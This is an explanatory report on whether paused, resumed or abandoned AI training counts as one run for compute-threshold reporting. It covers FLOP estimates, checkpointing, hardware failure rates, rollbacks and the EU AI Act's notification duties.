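# When paused, resumed or abandoned AI training counts as one training run for compute reporting

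## Training runs, compute thresholds and the problem of interruptions

A training run is the process in which a developer uses data to adjust an AI model's parameters. Several laws attach duties to models whose training takes more than a set number of arithmetic operations, called a compute threshold. The threshold is 10^25 operations in the European Union's AI Act and 10^26 in California. Training on this scale lasts weeks or months and may stop along the way. Some stops are unplanned interruptions, usually caused by hardware or software failures. Others are pauses, in which the developer stops training deliberately and may or may not resume it. A rule based on operation counts must specify whether training before and after a stop belongs to the same run.

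### What training consists of

The models these laws address are very large sets of numbers, called parameters, in a fixed arrangement called the architecture. During training, a computer feeds the model an example, compares the output with the correct one and changes the parameters slightly to shrink the difference. Construction Physics' *How to Train Your Robot* describes training this way for both language models and robots. With text, the example is part of a passage and the correct output is what comes next. The computer repeats this process over trillions of tokens, which are the word fragments developers split text into.

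The steps in this procedure do not have to follow each other closely in time. If the developer saves the parameters and the state of the training process in a file, known as a checkpoint, a computer can load that file a minute or half a year later and carry out the next step.

Developers train models in stages. Pre-training comes first and builds general abilities from a large, broad set of data. Post-training follows and includes fine-tuning, which continues training on a smaller set of chosen examples, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scored well. In one common form of reinforcement learning, the scores come from human judgements of the model's answers.

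Post-training's share of total training compute has grown quickly. Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) put fine-tuning at usually around 1% of pre-training compute and recommended that regulators count pre-training alone, advice that is now outdated. According to *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), by Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks AI development, most language models used about a hundred times more compute in pre-training than in post-training until around September 2024, when new methods made it worthwhile to increase the post-training share. Epoch AI thinks this is how OpenAI's GPT-5 could outperform GPT-4.5 on many tasks with less total training compute. By September 2026, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch post for its flagship model, listed reinforcement learning alongside pre-training among the "big bets" behind the model.

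So gaps in training can arise without any failure or pause. If pre-training ends in March and reinforcement learning starts in May, the model's training has a two-month gap, and a large part of the compute may be used after it.

### Counting the operations

The unit of training compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division on numbers in the format that computers use for fractions and decimals. Construction Physics' *How Much Computing Power is in a Data Center?* gives estimates of 2.3×10^21 FLOP for training GPT-2 and 2.1×10^25 for GPT-4, almost ten thousand times as many.

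FLOP measures the total number of operations performed and is easily confused with FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, likens the total to the distance a car has travelled. Heim and Koessler give the example of a single Nvidia A100 chip, which performs up to 312 trillion operations per second. In a week at full speed, it performs 1.9×10^20 FLOP. At that rate, the chip would need about ten thousand years to reach 10^26 FLOP.

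Two estimates of training compute are in general use, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out both. One works from the model and its data:

C = 6PD

In the formula C ≈ 6PD, C is the training compute in FLOP, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 is a rule of thumb for the number of operations per parameter per token. The forward pass takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and the backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change, takes about four. In one of the Commission's examples, a model has 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, so C is 7.5×10^22 FLOP. D counts a token every time it passes through the model, so for another model in the same annex, which went through 61 billion tokens 164 times, the Commission enters about 10 trillion.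 The formula fits dense models, where every parameter is used for every token. It suits pre-training better than reinforcement learning, where the model also uses operations to generate the attempts that are scored.

The other estimate works from the hardware:

C = N · L · H · U

N is the number of chips, L the time they are in use in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and U the utilisation, the average share of peak speed that the chips reach. U stays well below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other. The Commission's example is a language model that took 370,000 chip-hours to train on Nvidia's H100. At a peak of 989 teraFLOP (989×10^12 operations) per second and 50% utilisation, the training used roughly 6.5×10^23 FLOP.

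Idle time adds no compute in either formula. D does not grow while no tokens pass through the model. For the hardware formula, the Commission has developers calculate compute separately for each period with a constant number of chips and then add the results, so a period with no chips running has N = 0 and contributes zero.

### Why lawmakers count compute

These laws are meant to identify models that might do serious harm, early enough to require tests and security measures. Nobody can test a model's capabilities before it exists, but its training compute can be estimated in advance because a developer has to allocate chips and money before a large run can start. The Commission relies on this planning when it expects developers to estimate the total before the large pre-training run begins. Compute also combines the size of the model and the amount of data in a single figure, so legislators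 don't need to set a separate limit for each.

The link between compute and capability rests on scaling laws, regularities that researchers have measured across many models. As compute, parameters and data increase together, a model's error on unseen material falls along a fairly smooth curve. Practical abilities improve less smoothly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that during GPT-3's development, early models scored close to zero on arithmetic, and the ability then appeared rather suddenly at about 2×10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to how the tests score answers. Either way, compute is a usable guide to a model's general capability but a poor guide to any particular skill.

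Heim and Koessler add that training compute is inexpensive to calculate and that outsiders, such as the companies that rent out the chips, can check it without learning trade secrets. Because compute tracks cost, they say, most small firms and university groups fall below the threshold. They also argue that the measure is hard to evade, since a developer who cuts compute to stay under the threshold will generally end up with a weaker and less risky model.

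This last argument assumes that the count cannot fall while the compute stays the same. A rule that restarts the count at zero after each stop would break this assumption, because the count would fall even though the model keeps everything it learned before the stop.

Compute is still a rough proxy. Research on language models suggests that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling compute about every nine months, and GPT-5 outperforms an older model that took more compute to train. Heim and Koessler conclude that a threshold should serve as a first filter. Crossing it should trigger a notice to the regulator and an evaluation of the model, and the final choice of safeguards should depend on the results of that evaluation.

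If that is the purpose of a threshold, it affects how a rule should treat gaps in training. A rule that wrongly joins two stretches of training makes the developer file a notice and run some tests it could have skipped, while a rule that wrongly separates them may let a powerful model escape scrutiny altogether. Joining too much therefore seems the less serious mistake, though the difference shrinks as a law attaches more duties directly to the threshold.

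### A run with a five-month gap

Suppose a developer trains a model on 50,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 989 teraFLOP per second, at 40% utilisation. Together the chips perform about 2×10^19 operations per second, or 1.7×10^24 per day. Training runs for about 41 days, stops for five months, and then continues from the last checkpoint for about 23 days. Each stretch of training between a start and the next stop is a segment.

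| Stretch | Length | FLOP performed | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First segment | 41 days | 7×10^25 | 7×10^25 |
| Stop | 5 months | 0 | 7×10^25 |
| Second segment | 23 days | 4×10^25 | 1.1×10^26 |

Neither segment exceeds 10^26 on its own, but together they do. Entering the whole seven months as L while leaving U at 40% gives about 3.7×10^26, more than three times the true figure. Averaged over all seven months, idle time included, utilisation is about 12%, and using that value for U gives the correct total of 1.1×10^26.

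The case raises three separate questions. The first is whether the rule adds the compute from the two segments. If the count resets at the restart, the developer has two runs, of 7×10^25 and 4×10^25, and does not have to report either under a threshold of 10^26. If the rule counts all the compute used to train the model, the total passes 10^26 on about the eighteenth day after the restart.

The five-month pause also raises the question of what the developer must report while no chips are running. The operation count stays at 7×10^25 throughout the pause, but the reporting duties may depend on what the developer originally planned. If it planned from the outset to reach 1.1×10^26 and notified the regulator, it matters whether anyone must then tell the regulator about the stop, a new date or a change of plan. If it planned to finish at 7×10^25 and decided to continue only in the fourth month,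 it had nothing to notify at the start, and that decision is the earliest event that could trigger a duty to report.

The remaining question is when the run is over. A finished run, a paused run and an abandoned one can look alike from outside, because in each case the chips have gone to other work and a checkpoint sits in storage, usable for as long as somebody keeps it. A five-month gap is long by industry standards. Epoch AI argues on economic grounds that training runs of more than about nine months are sub-optimal, and finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, a rate at which it roughly doubles in five months. After such a gap, a developer might well drop the old checkpoint and start a bigger run, but it might equally resume the old one, so the length of the gap alone does not show whether the run is over.

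A rule can decide separately whether a developer must keep filing reports and whether its earlier compute still counts. It could end periodic reports after a long pause in training, but still include the earlier 7×10^25 operations in the total if training resumes from the old checkpoint. This is harder if the law relies only on the word "run", because a finding that the run has ended for reporting purposes would also reset the count to zero.

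### Near the threshold and far above it

How much the answers matter depends on how far a run is from the threshold. As of September 2026, Epoch AI listed xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at approximately 5×10^26 FLOP. GPT-6 Astra may have used more. Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that, according to OpenAI, the model came out of the company's largest run ever, on more than 100,000 chips. Even at the speed of the chips in the example, 100,000 chips would pass 10^26 FLOP in about 29 days. OpenAI used Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*.

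For a run of 5×10^26 operations, whether the segments count as one run mainly affects when duties begin and end. A single stop cannot bring such a run under a threshold of 10^26, because at least one of the two segments must reach 2.5×10^26. But the date it crosses the threshold can change. On the example's cluster, a run that stops on day 50 and later resumes passes 10^26 on the 59th day of training if the rule adds the segments, and on the 109th if it does not. The same applies to the example run under the European threshold of 10^25, which the cluster passes on the sixth day, because each segment exceeds that threshold alone.

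When total compute is near the threshold, whether the segments count as one run determines whether the developer has any duties at all. With a total of 1.1×10^26, a stop at almost any moment between the sixth and the 58th of the 64 training days leaves both segments below 10^26. A single well-timed stop can do the same for any total up to 2×10^26. Some real models are in or near this range. Epoch AI estimates training compute at 6.4×10^25 for GPT-4.5 and 1.5×10^26 for Claude Opus 4. It labels the Opus figure speculative and gives a probable range of 5×10^25 to 2×10^26.

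A regulator cannot use estimates of this kind to determine whether a run crossed the threshold. Epoch AI regards even the records it labels "confident" as accurate only within a factor of three. The developer's own figures are better but can still be inconclusive, since the European Commission accepts an error margin of 30% and the example exceeds 10^26 by only 10%. If the chips had run at 36% utilisation instead of 40% over the same 64 days, the total would have been 9.9×10^25. Adding the segments therefore does not settle every marginal case, but that difference is small compared with the 7×10^25 that restarting the count would leave out.

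Such cases will probably become more common. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected around 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 (10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one) and more than 200 by 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecast between 45 and 148 by the end of 2028. Both forecasts extrapolate from public records of released models, so they miss runs that developers abandoned or never disclosed. Epoch's figure also depends on whether further training is counted as producing a new model. Epoch counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because DeepSeek made R1 by post-training V3, but it warns that some policy frameworks may count each deployed version separately.

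As the largest training runs move further beyond 10^26 operations, runs near that threshold will increasingly come from developers just behind the leading ones. These developers have less money for compliance and would benefit more if the compute count restarted at zero after an interruption.

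## How training is stopped, saved and restarted

Large training runs stop much more often than the run in the example, which has a single five-month gap. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 stops in 54 days of pre-training for Meta's largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters. Meta was still training one model, because after each stop the work carried on from a checkpoint. A restart after five months works in the same way, so a rule written for long pauses will also apply to these short stops unless it excludes them.

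### What a checkpoint stores

Training proceeds in steps, and each step updates the model's parameters using one batch of examples. Between steps, the training software can save a checkpoint, which contains everything the next step depends on.

| Stored item | What it is for | Effect of leaving it out |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Hold what the model has learned | Training starts from nothing |
| Optimiser state | Smooths and scales each change | Large or erratic changes after the restart |
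| Learning-rate position | Sets how big the changes should be at this point | Changes of the wrong size |
| Place in the data | Determines which examples come next | The model sees some examples again or misses others |
| Random-number states | Fix the shuffling and other random choices | Training continues along a slightly different path |

The optimiser is the procedure that uses the computed corrections to change the parameters. Most developers of language models use a version of Adam, which keeps two running averages for every parameter, one of its recent corrections and one of their squares. These averages take up most of a checkpoint. *DataStates-LLM* (Maurya, Rafique and colleagues, 2026) lists 25 gigabytes of parameters and 148 gigabytes of optimiser state for a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters. *LLMTailor* (2026), which describes a tool for making checkpoints smaller, says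 a full checkpoint is at least seven times the size of the model.

A complete checkpoint allows a nearly exact continuation. *SOLAR* (2026), a paper on a system that adjusts the learning rate automatically, tested this by raising the rate eightfold to upset a training run and then restoring all the items in the table. The restored run matched the undisturbed one to within 3×10^-7 and drew the same examples. *CropCop* (2026), a report on a small image model for plant diseases, describes training under a platform's session limits. Its developers saved the full state so that an interrupted session would not silently become "a different experiment".

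### From the stop to the next step

After a failure, a person or program has to notice it, find the faulty machine, replace it, load the last checkpoint and redo the steps completed since it was saved. Wan, Liu and colleagues timed these stages on ByteDance's clusters in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025). When a failure produces an error message, detecting it takes about a minute and finding the machine takes 2 to 15 minutes. Before ByteDance built a faster method, restarting a job on about 10,000 chips often took more than another ten minutes. Some failures give no clear signal, and engineers spent over an hour and a half diagnosing one job that had stopped making progress.

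*PHOENIX* (2026), a paper on faster recovery, gives the time needed to redo lost work as R · t, where R is the number of steps since the last checkpoint and t is the time per step. Developers of the 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM saved every three hours, according to *BLOOM* (2022). Wan and colleagues mention intervals of 30 minutes or 100 steps as typical of later practice, and ByteDance's own system can save after every step with less than 0.9% overhead. If the 50,000-chip cluster from the earlier example saved every 30 minutes, a failure would lose 15 minutes of work on average. That is about 1.8×10^22 FLOP, roughly eight times the training compute of GPT-2.

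A planned stop need not lose any progress, because the operator can save first. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) describes a team that added the ability to save before stopping, and made saves more frequent, before training a 123-billion-parameter model. The team lost less progress than in an earlier run.

A restart continues exactly the same computation only if the hardware and software also match. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. Chips working in parallel do not always add in the same order. Developers can force a fixed order, which *DASH* (2026) calls increasingly standard in industry, although it can slow one common component of the computation by up to 37.9%. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that, even with such settings, the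 guidance for PyTorch, a widely used training framework, generally does not guarantee identical results across chip generations or software versions.

After some changes to their code, ByteDance's engineers go back several steps and test whether the loss, which measures the model's error, follows the old curve bit for bit. A developer resuming after five months on newer chips would probably fail this test, but only because of differences in rounding. The number of chips can also change. *Goku* (2025) describes training a video model with software that redistributes a checkpoint over a larger or smaller cluster. A legal definition that required "the same computation" would therefore exclude restarts that engineers regard as ordinary.

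### How often training stops

Published figures on stops cover different things, and the averages in the last column below are only approximate.

| Training | Chips | Period | Stops recorded | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B | 992 | 2 months | at least 35 manual and an estimated 70 automatic restarts | 14 hours |
| Llama 3 405B | up to 16,384 | 54 days | 466 | 2.8 hours |
| ByteDance, dense model | 9,600 | 3 months | 175 | 12 hours |
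| ByteDance, sparse model | 9,600 | 1 month | 125 | 6 hours |
| Solar Open | 504 | 73 days | 224 sessions | 8 hours |

The Llama 3 record is the most detailed. Of the 466 stops, 47 were planned, for firmware upgrades or changes to the configuration or data, and 419 were unexpected. Meta attributes about 78% of the unexpected stops to confirmed or suspected hardware problems, and staff had to intervene significantly only three times. Meta also reports that more than 90% of the elapsed time went into useful training, so the average stop took less than 17 minutes away from training. The unexpected stops came about 3.1 hours apart. Wan and colleagues cite the Llama 3 figure as one hardware failure every 2.78 hours, but that interval corresponds to all 466 stops, including the planned ones.

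The OPT-175B row, from Meta's earlier report *OPT* (2022), counts only restarts caused by hardware. Even so, it gives about one stop per 570 days of work by a single chip, compared with about one per 1,900 days in the Llama 3 record. Chips may have become more reliable, or Meta may have become better at running them, but clusters grew faster than reliability improved, so the time between stops became shorter.

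ByteDance's two rows are totals of the incidents that Wan and colleagues list for two production jobs. The sparse model stopped about twice as often as the dense one. They explain that sparse models need more custom code, which leads to more manual restarts and more returns to an earlier version of the code. The Solar Open row is the least comparable because some of its 224 multi-machine sessions may have been tests or failed launches. The figure comes from *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a report by the infrastructure company Lablup on the cluster that trained this 102-billion-parameter model. In twelve cases the software retried automatically after a failure, making 73 attempts in all, but only four of the twelve ended in a successful restart. A developer may therefore launch the same training several times before it completes a new step.

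Smaller clusters can run for days without a failure. BLOOM's developers lost one or two of their 384 chips a week, and *LLM360 K2* (2025) reports hardware trouble almost every week on 480 chips. Lablup cites an estimate that a cluster of 100,000 chips would have a failure about every 30 minutes, and GPT-6 Astra's training used more chips than that.

### Why training stops

Hardware failure and maintenance account for most of the stops in these records. *TrainMover* (2024), a paper on keeping training going through such events, separates those the operator knows about in advance from those that crash the job without notice. The distinction is useful to engineers because they have time to save only when they have notice. It is less useful for a law, because a restart after an unplanned stop can include a deliberate change. ByteDance's engineers hold non-urgent changes until the next failure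 and install them during that restart, or after 24 hours if nothing fails. In the two large jobs, manual restarts for new code or data made up 11% and 25% of all incidents.

Developers also stop training because it has become unstable. The loss normally falls along a fairly smooth curve but sometimes spikes, and a large spike can damage the model. Developers usually respond by rolling back, which means returning to an earlier checkpoint and discarding the training done since. Google's PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model from 2022, had roughly 20 spikes, according to *COPUS* (2026). After each spike, its developers went back about 100 steps and skipped the data that had set it off. OPT's developers lowered the learning rate before restarting.

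Skipping data may not stop loss spikes. In *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026), researchers rolled back training and skipped every batch with an unusually high loss, but the spikes returned later. They suspect that the instability lies in the parameters and the optimiser state, in which case a recent checkpoint already contains it.

*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes a case that fits this explanation. Near step 199,555 of the first pre-training phase of the team's 375-billion-parameter model, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. The team restarted from step 199,500, but five of the six attempts that reached step 199,538 failed there again. Restarting from step 196,000 got training past that point. New spikes appeared later, and the monitoring software restarted training from step 200,500 more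 than forty times before a rollback to step 200,000 stopped them.

The K2 Team's software saves a checkpoint every 250 steps, and the team uses "rollback" only for a return to a checkpoint older than the latest one. By that definition, it made 40 rollbacks during pre-training, the longest of 4,217 steps, or about 1% of the total. Each left behind a branch, a continuation from a shared checkpoint, that did not lead to the final model. Some developers handle smaller spikes without rolling back. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), the report on a model called Ling, describes software that cancels the harmful update and feeds the same data in again later.

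Training may also stop because the chips are needed for other work. *MoFa* (2025), a paper on predicting training performance, lists reallocating resources as one of the human interventions that interrupt training. The K2 Team shared its cluster with other users under priority rules that allowed one job to displace another. *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) covers a Spanish-led family of models, the largest of which needed an estimated 215 days of training. Once the cluster had opened to other users, every restarted job had to join a queue. The length of the gap then depended partly on how busy the cluster was, so it is not a reliable sign of the developer's plans for the model.

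Developers may also pause training for safety, as some announced in 2026, or stop for commercial reasons, for example because a competitor's model is already better. In both cases the developer saves a checkpoint and releases the chips, just as it would for maintenance. The reason for a stop is some evidence of what the developer intends, but it cannot show whether training will continue, because a company can return to a model it gave up for commercial reasons and may never resume one it paused for safety.

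### Restarts that change the training

Many restarts also change how the model is trained. Wan and colleagues describe pre-training as a sequence of up to five stages: a small trial, a long general stage, a stage with more mathematics and code, a stage with longer texts, and an optional final stage on selected data. Developers change the software and data between stages, and sometimes the number of machines. Meta also adjusted the Llama 3 data during pre-training, adding more non-English text and more recent web pages. It then lengthened the context, the amount of text the model can take in at once, from about 8,000 to 128,000 tokens in six steps, training on some 800 billion tokens.

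After pre-training K2-Horizon's largest model on 7.05 trillion tokens, the team switched to a new mix of data, discarded the optimiser state, reset the step counter to one and raised the learning rate from almost zero to its old peak over 1,000 steps. Only the parameters and the architecture carried over unchanged. Training then continued for another 8.05 trillion tokens. The average loss rose from 0.88 at the end of the first phase to 1.10 at the start of the second, although the change of data makes the two values hard to compare.

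This sparse model uses only about 23.6 billion of its parameters for each token, so the formula C ≈ 6PD gives 1.0×10^24 FLOP for the first phase and 1.1×10^24 FLOP for the second. A rule that started a new run whenever the developer reset the counter or the optimiser would split the total into two runs of roughly equal size.

A developer can make a bigger change by adding parameters, for instance by duplicating some layers of a trained model and continuing to train the larger version. The old checkpoint no longer fits the new architecture exactly, and the optimiser has no averages for the added parameters, but much of the earlier learning carries over. Because P in the formula changes, the developer has to calculate compute separately for the periods before and after the change, then add the two.

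The switch to reinforcement learning can split training into several branches. The K2 Team trained five versions of its largest model in parallel from the same checkpoint, one each for search, office work, tool use, scientific reasoning and following instructions. It then merged their parameters into a single model, which took a few minutes, and fine-tuned the result. A definition of a run as a single unbroken sequence of training does not fit this process.

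### Learning-rate schedules and late continuation

The learning rate controls how much the parameters change in each step. High rates let the model learn quickly but leave the parameters jittery, so developers lower the rate towards the end to let the model settle. For Llama 3, Meta used a cosine schedule, which raises the rate to a peak and then lowers it along a smooth curve:

η(t) = η_min + ½(η_max − η_min)(1 + cos(πt/T))

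Here η is the learning rate, t the number of steps since the peak and T the planned number of steps from the peak to the end. Meta set the minimum rate at 1% of the peak. Because the formula includes T, the developer has to choose the length of the run in advance, and the choice affects the rate at every step. If the developer continues training after T, the rate is so low that the model learns little. Raising the rate again tends to make the model temporarily worse.

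A schedule that holds the learning rate constant and lowers it only in a final stretch avoids this. Until that stretch begins, the developer can stop at any checkpoint and continue at the same rate a day or half a year later, without deciding in advance how long the run will be. It can also copy a checkpoint, lower the rate on the copy to produce a finished model, and keep the original for further training. The K2 Team held the rate constant throughout pre-training for five of its six models. It replaced part of the usual decline by averaging the last few checkpoints, then lowered the rate to 10% of its peak in the next stage. The team suspects that the constant rate is why spikes occurred throughout pre-training in these five models. In the smallest model, which had a cosine schedule, 91% of spikes fell in the first 40% of pre-training.

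This affects what a regulator can learn from the files. In the earlier example, training stopped after 41 days and later continued for 23 more. With Meta's version of the cosine schedule, ignoring the short initial rise, the learning rate on day 41 would be 1% of its peak if the developer had planned to finish that day, but about 29% if it had planned to train for 64 days. With a constant rate, the checkpoint would be the same under either plan. As more developers use constant schedules, it becomes harder to tell from a checkpoint whether the developer had finished or only paused.

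### What a definition has to allow for

Engineers have no fixed definition of "run" that a law could adopt. Wan and colleagues count every restart as a new run, so they report 28 runs in ten days for one model on about 1,000 chips. Lablup uses "session" for a unit that continues through restarts. The K2 Team treats the whole pre-training of its largest model as one run in two phases, but its published logs for that model contain eight runs.

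If every launch of the training software counted as a run, compute thresholds would stop working. With one stop every 2.8 hours, as for Llama 3, the 64 training days in the example would consist of about 550 runs averaging 2×10^23 FLOP, or 2% of the European threshold. Ordinary hardware failures would keep the developer below the threshold without any deliberate effort. Larger clusters fail more often because they have more chips, so they would divide the same training time into even more runs.

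A law could instead ignore unplanned interruptions and start a new run after every deliberate stop or change. Most hardware failures would then not start a new run, but Llama 3's pre-training would still be split at dozens of planned stops. Many of ByteDance's restarts would fall into both categories, because the company installs changes after failures. Starting a new run only after a gap of some minimum length would work better for short stops. It would not settle whether K2-Horizon's second phase is a new run, because the important changes there were unrelated to how long training had stopped.

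All these restarts inherit parameters from earlier training. A law that uses inherited parameters to add up compute needs some other event to mark the end of a run. Otherwise, the run would last as long as anyone continued to train those parameters. Suppose a developer builds each year's model by training the previous year's further. After five years it would have released five models from one run, and the run would still be open. Any duty tied to the end of training would never fall due, and a small update to the fifth model would belong to the same run as the first model's pre-training.

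## What current rules count: a run, a model or a developer

Most existing rules avoid part of this difficulty by counting compute per model instead of per training run. The European Union adds up the compute that goes into a model. California and New York also count by model, but they place the resulting duties on a "frontier developer", and a developer can gain that status before finishing the model. Only a 2024 US federal proposal set its threshold per training run, and it never took effect.

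The example from the first section, with 7×10^25 operations before a five-month stop and 4×10^25 after it, shows how these rules differ. The European threshold is a tenth of the American ones, so the European version uses a tenth of the compute. In that version, a cluster of 5,000 chips performs 7×10^24 operations, stops for five months and then performs another 4×10^24.

### The EU's unit is the model

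Article 51(2) of the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" when "the cumulative amount of computation used for its training" exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations. The European Commission's *Article 51* page gives this text as it stood on 27 July 2026. High impact capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model with them is a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", and its provider must evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure.

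In the provision, "its" refers to the model, and "cumulative" suggests a sum of all the computation used to train it. The provision does not mention runs. A five-month pause therefore does not obviously reset the count unless the training after it produces a different model, and the Act has no test for when that happens.

The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 read "model" broadly because techniques such as merging the parameters of several models make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins. Under paragraph 23, a model's lifecycle starts with the large pre-training run, and any further development by the same provider, before or after release, counts as part of the same model.

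On this reading, the two segments in the example belong to one model with 1.1×10^25 operations, which is above the threshold, regardless of how long training stopped or why. The concept of a run is used only to mark the start of the model's lifecycle, which excludes small experimental runs before that point.

Treating the restart as a new model would do little to help a developer avoid the threshold, because paragraph 121 requires a provider that starts from existing parameters to include the compute that trained them. A developer might still argue that the restart was itself a large pre-training run and so began a new model, and the guidelines do not directly rule this out. K2-Horizon's second phase, for instance, used more data than its first and began with a fresh optimiser. But the total is 1.1×10^25 whether the developer has one model or two, so the dispute would only affect how many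 sets of documents it must keep. The count starts again from zero only if the developer leaves the old checkpoint unused and trains from scratch.

The Commission's reading is weaker if the developer releases the 7×10^24 checkpoint during the stop and resumes training afterwards. The European Commission's *Recital 111* page contains a recital, an explanatory passage at the front of an EU law, that describes cumulative compute as covering activities intended to improve the model "prior to deployment", such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The developer could argue that the later 4×10^24 operations came after deployment and do not count. The Commission's guidelines suggest that they do count, since they tell providers to monitor compute throughout the lifecycle, which continues after release. The recital's wording can also support the Commission, because the improved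 version will have its own deployment and all 1.1×10^25 operations come before it.

Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle such a question authoritatively. The guidelines do not bind providers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them, so a provider that prefers the narrower reading risks a dispute.

If a different company resumes the training, the Commission generally considers that company a provider only if it uses more than a third as much compute as was used to train the original model.

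### What belongs in the European total

As a general rule, the European Commission wants providers to count all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities. In an annex, it lists examples of compute to include and exclude, and says the exclusions may change as the technology does.

| Activity | Counted towards 10^25? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and other training that changes the model's parameters | Yes |
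| Generating synthetic training data that is not publicly accessible, including samples the provider discards | Yes |
| Training the existing parameters from which the model starts, or which the provider merges into it | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Evaluations and red-teaming (attempts to provoke harmful behaviour) | No |
| Research and failed experiments that help only through what people learn from them | No |
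| Training a "parent" model whose outputs teach this one, a method known as distillation | No |
| Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers in reinforcement learning | No |
| Recalculating intermediate results to save memory | No |

The list shows that some computation done while training is paused can still count. If the developer spends the five months testing the checkpoint, the total stays at 7×10^24 operations. If it uses some of its chips to generate private training data for the second segment, those operations count, even for samples it discards. In the Commission's example, a provider that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten must count the compute for all 100. Suppose the developer plans a shorter second segment of 2.5×10^24 operations, for a total of 9.5×10^24. Using another 10^24 operations to generate such data during the pause would take the model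 over the threshold.

The annex has no entry for training that a developer discards in a rollback. The discarded operations changed the parameters, which is a reason to include them. But those changes are not in the final model, so it is hard to say that the operations contributed to its capabilities. The rule on discarded data supports counting them, but the exclusion for failed experiments is a reason to leave them out.

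The Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video, though it allows exceptions both for models that meet this test and for models that don't. It counts training compute more narrowly for models without systemic risk, including only operations that directly contribute to changes in the parameters, which excludes synthetic data generation. The paused checkpoint in the example exceeds 10^23 operations on either measure. If the developer releases it in that state, the ordinary duties on documentation, copyright and training data can apply even though the systemic-risk duties do not.

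Providers may choose how to estimate the total, provided that in their best judgement the result is accurate to within 30%. They must document their method and assumptions. They must also count every operation equally, even when training uses shorter, less exact numbers. They may add up separate periods, as in the example.

With a 30% margin, a provider that estimates 8×10^24 in good faith may have a true total of 1.04×10^25, which is above the threshold. Under the guidelines, providers are to compare their estimate with the threshold, but there is no instruction for cases where the margin extends across it. A developer that pauses a run can improve its estimate before resuming, because it has already measured the first segment and only needs to predict the second.

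### When the European duties begin

According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the provider must notify the Commission without delay, and no later than two weeks after the model meets the condition "or it becomes known that it will be met". The duty applies this early because large training runs require advance planning, according to Recital 112 as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

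Under the guidelines, the provider estimates the model's cumulative compute before the large pre-training run starts. If the estimate meets the threshold, the provider notifies the Commission, giving the figure to two significant digits and describing the method. If the estimate is lower, the provider monitors actual and expected compute during training and for the rest of the model's lifecycle, and notifies the Commission if the forecast changes. The provider may have to give notice if the model is reasonably likely to cross the threshold and the provider can reasonably foresee this.

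What this means for the paused run depends on the developer's plan:

- If the developer planned 1.1×10^25 operations from the outset, its estimate triggers the notice before training begins. The stop does not create a second duty to notify.
- If it planned to finish at 7×10^24 and decides in the fourth month of the stop to continue, the two weeks run from that decision. The notice falls due while no chips are running, and probably before the restart.
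- If it resumes for what it expects to be a short period and then keeps going, the duty arises once it can foresee the crossing. If it learned of the crossing only when it happened, on about the eighteenth day after the restart, the two weeks would end on day 32, after the 23-day segment had finished.

The last case would be hard to defend, since the guidelines require monitoring so that providers can anticipate crossing the threshold. Still, it shows that the rule depends on what a company knew and when. For a paused run, the evidence of this is likely to be budgets, chip reservations and internal decisions about restarting.

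The duties to assess and reduce systemic risks start later than the duty to notify. According to the guidelines, they apply when the model meets the threshold. In the example, this happens only after training restarts, so a developer that notified before training began could be free of these duties for the whole pause. Once they apply, the provider must assess risks continuously throughout the model's lifecycle. The Commission does not explain what it expects for the part of the lifecycle before that point.

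Neither Article 52 nor the guidelines require a provider to report that training has stopped, the finishing date has moved or the planned compute has been reduced. There is also no procedure for withdrawing a notice. If a provider gives notice of a model planned at 1.1×10^25 operations and abandons training at 7×10^24, the presumption never takes effect, but the notice remains on file. Providers may argue, when they notify, that their model poses no systemic risk despite its compute. That procedure is meant for unusual models that meet the threshold, and it is poorly suited to a model that will never reach it. The Commission has a practical reason to want corrections, because Article 52 requires it to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk.

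It is also unclear whether a company that abandons a run before any release counts as a provider. The Act defines a provider as someone who develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A company that abandons a run before release never places the model on the market. The European Commission's published answers on the guidelines partly avoid this problem by asking providers to notify models that are "to be placed on the EU market", so an intention to release would be enough at the time of the notice. If the company then abandons the model and no longer intends to release it, the reason for treating it as a provider seems to disappear, although no text confirms this.

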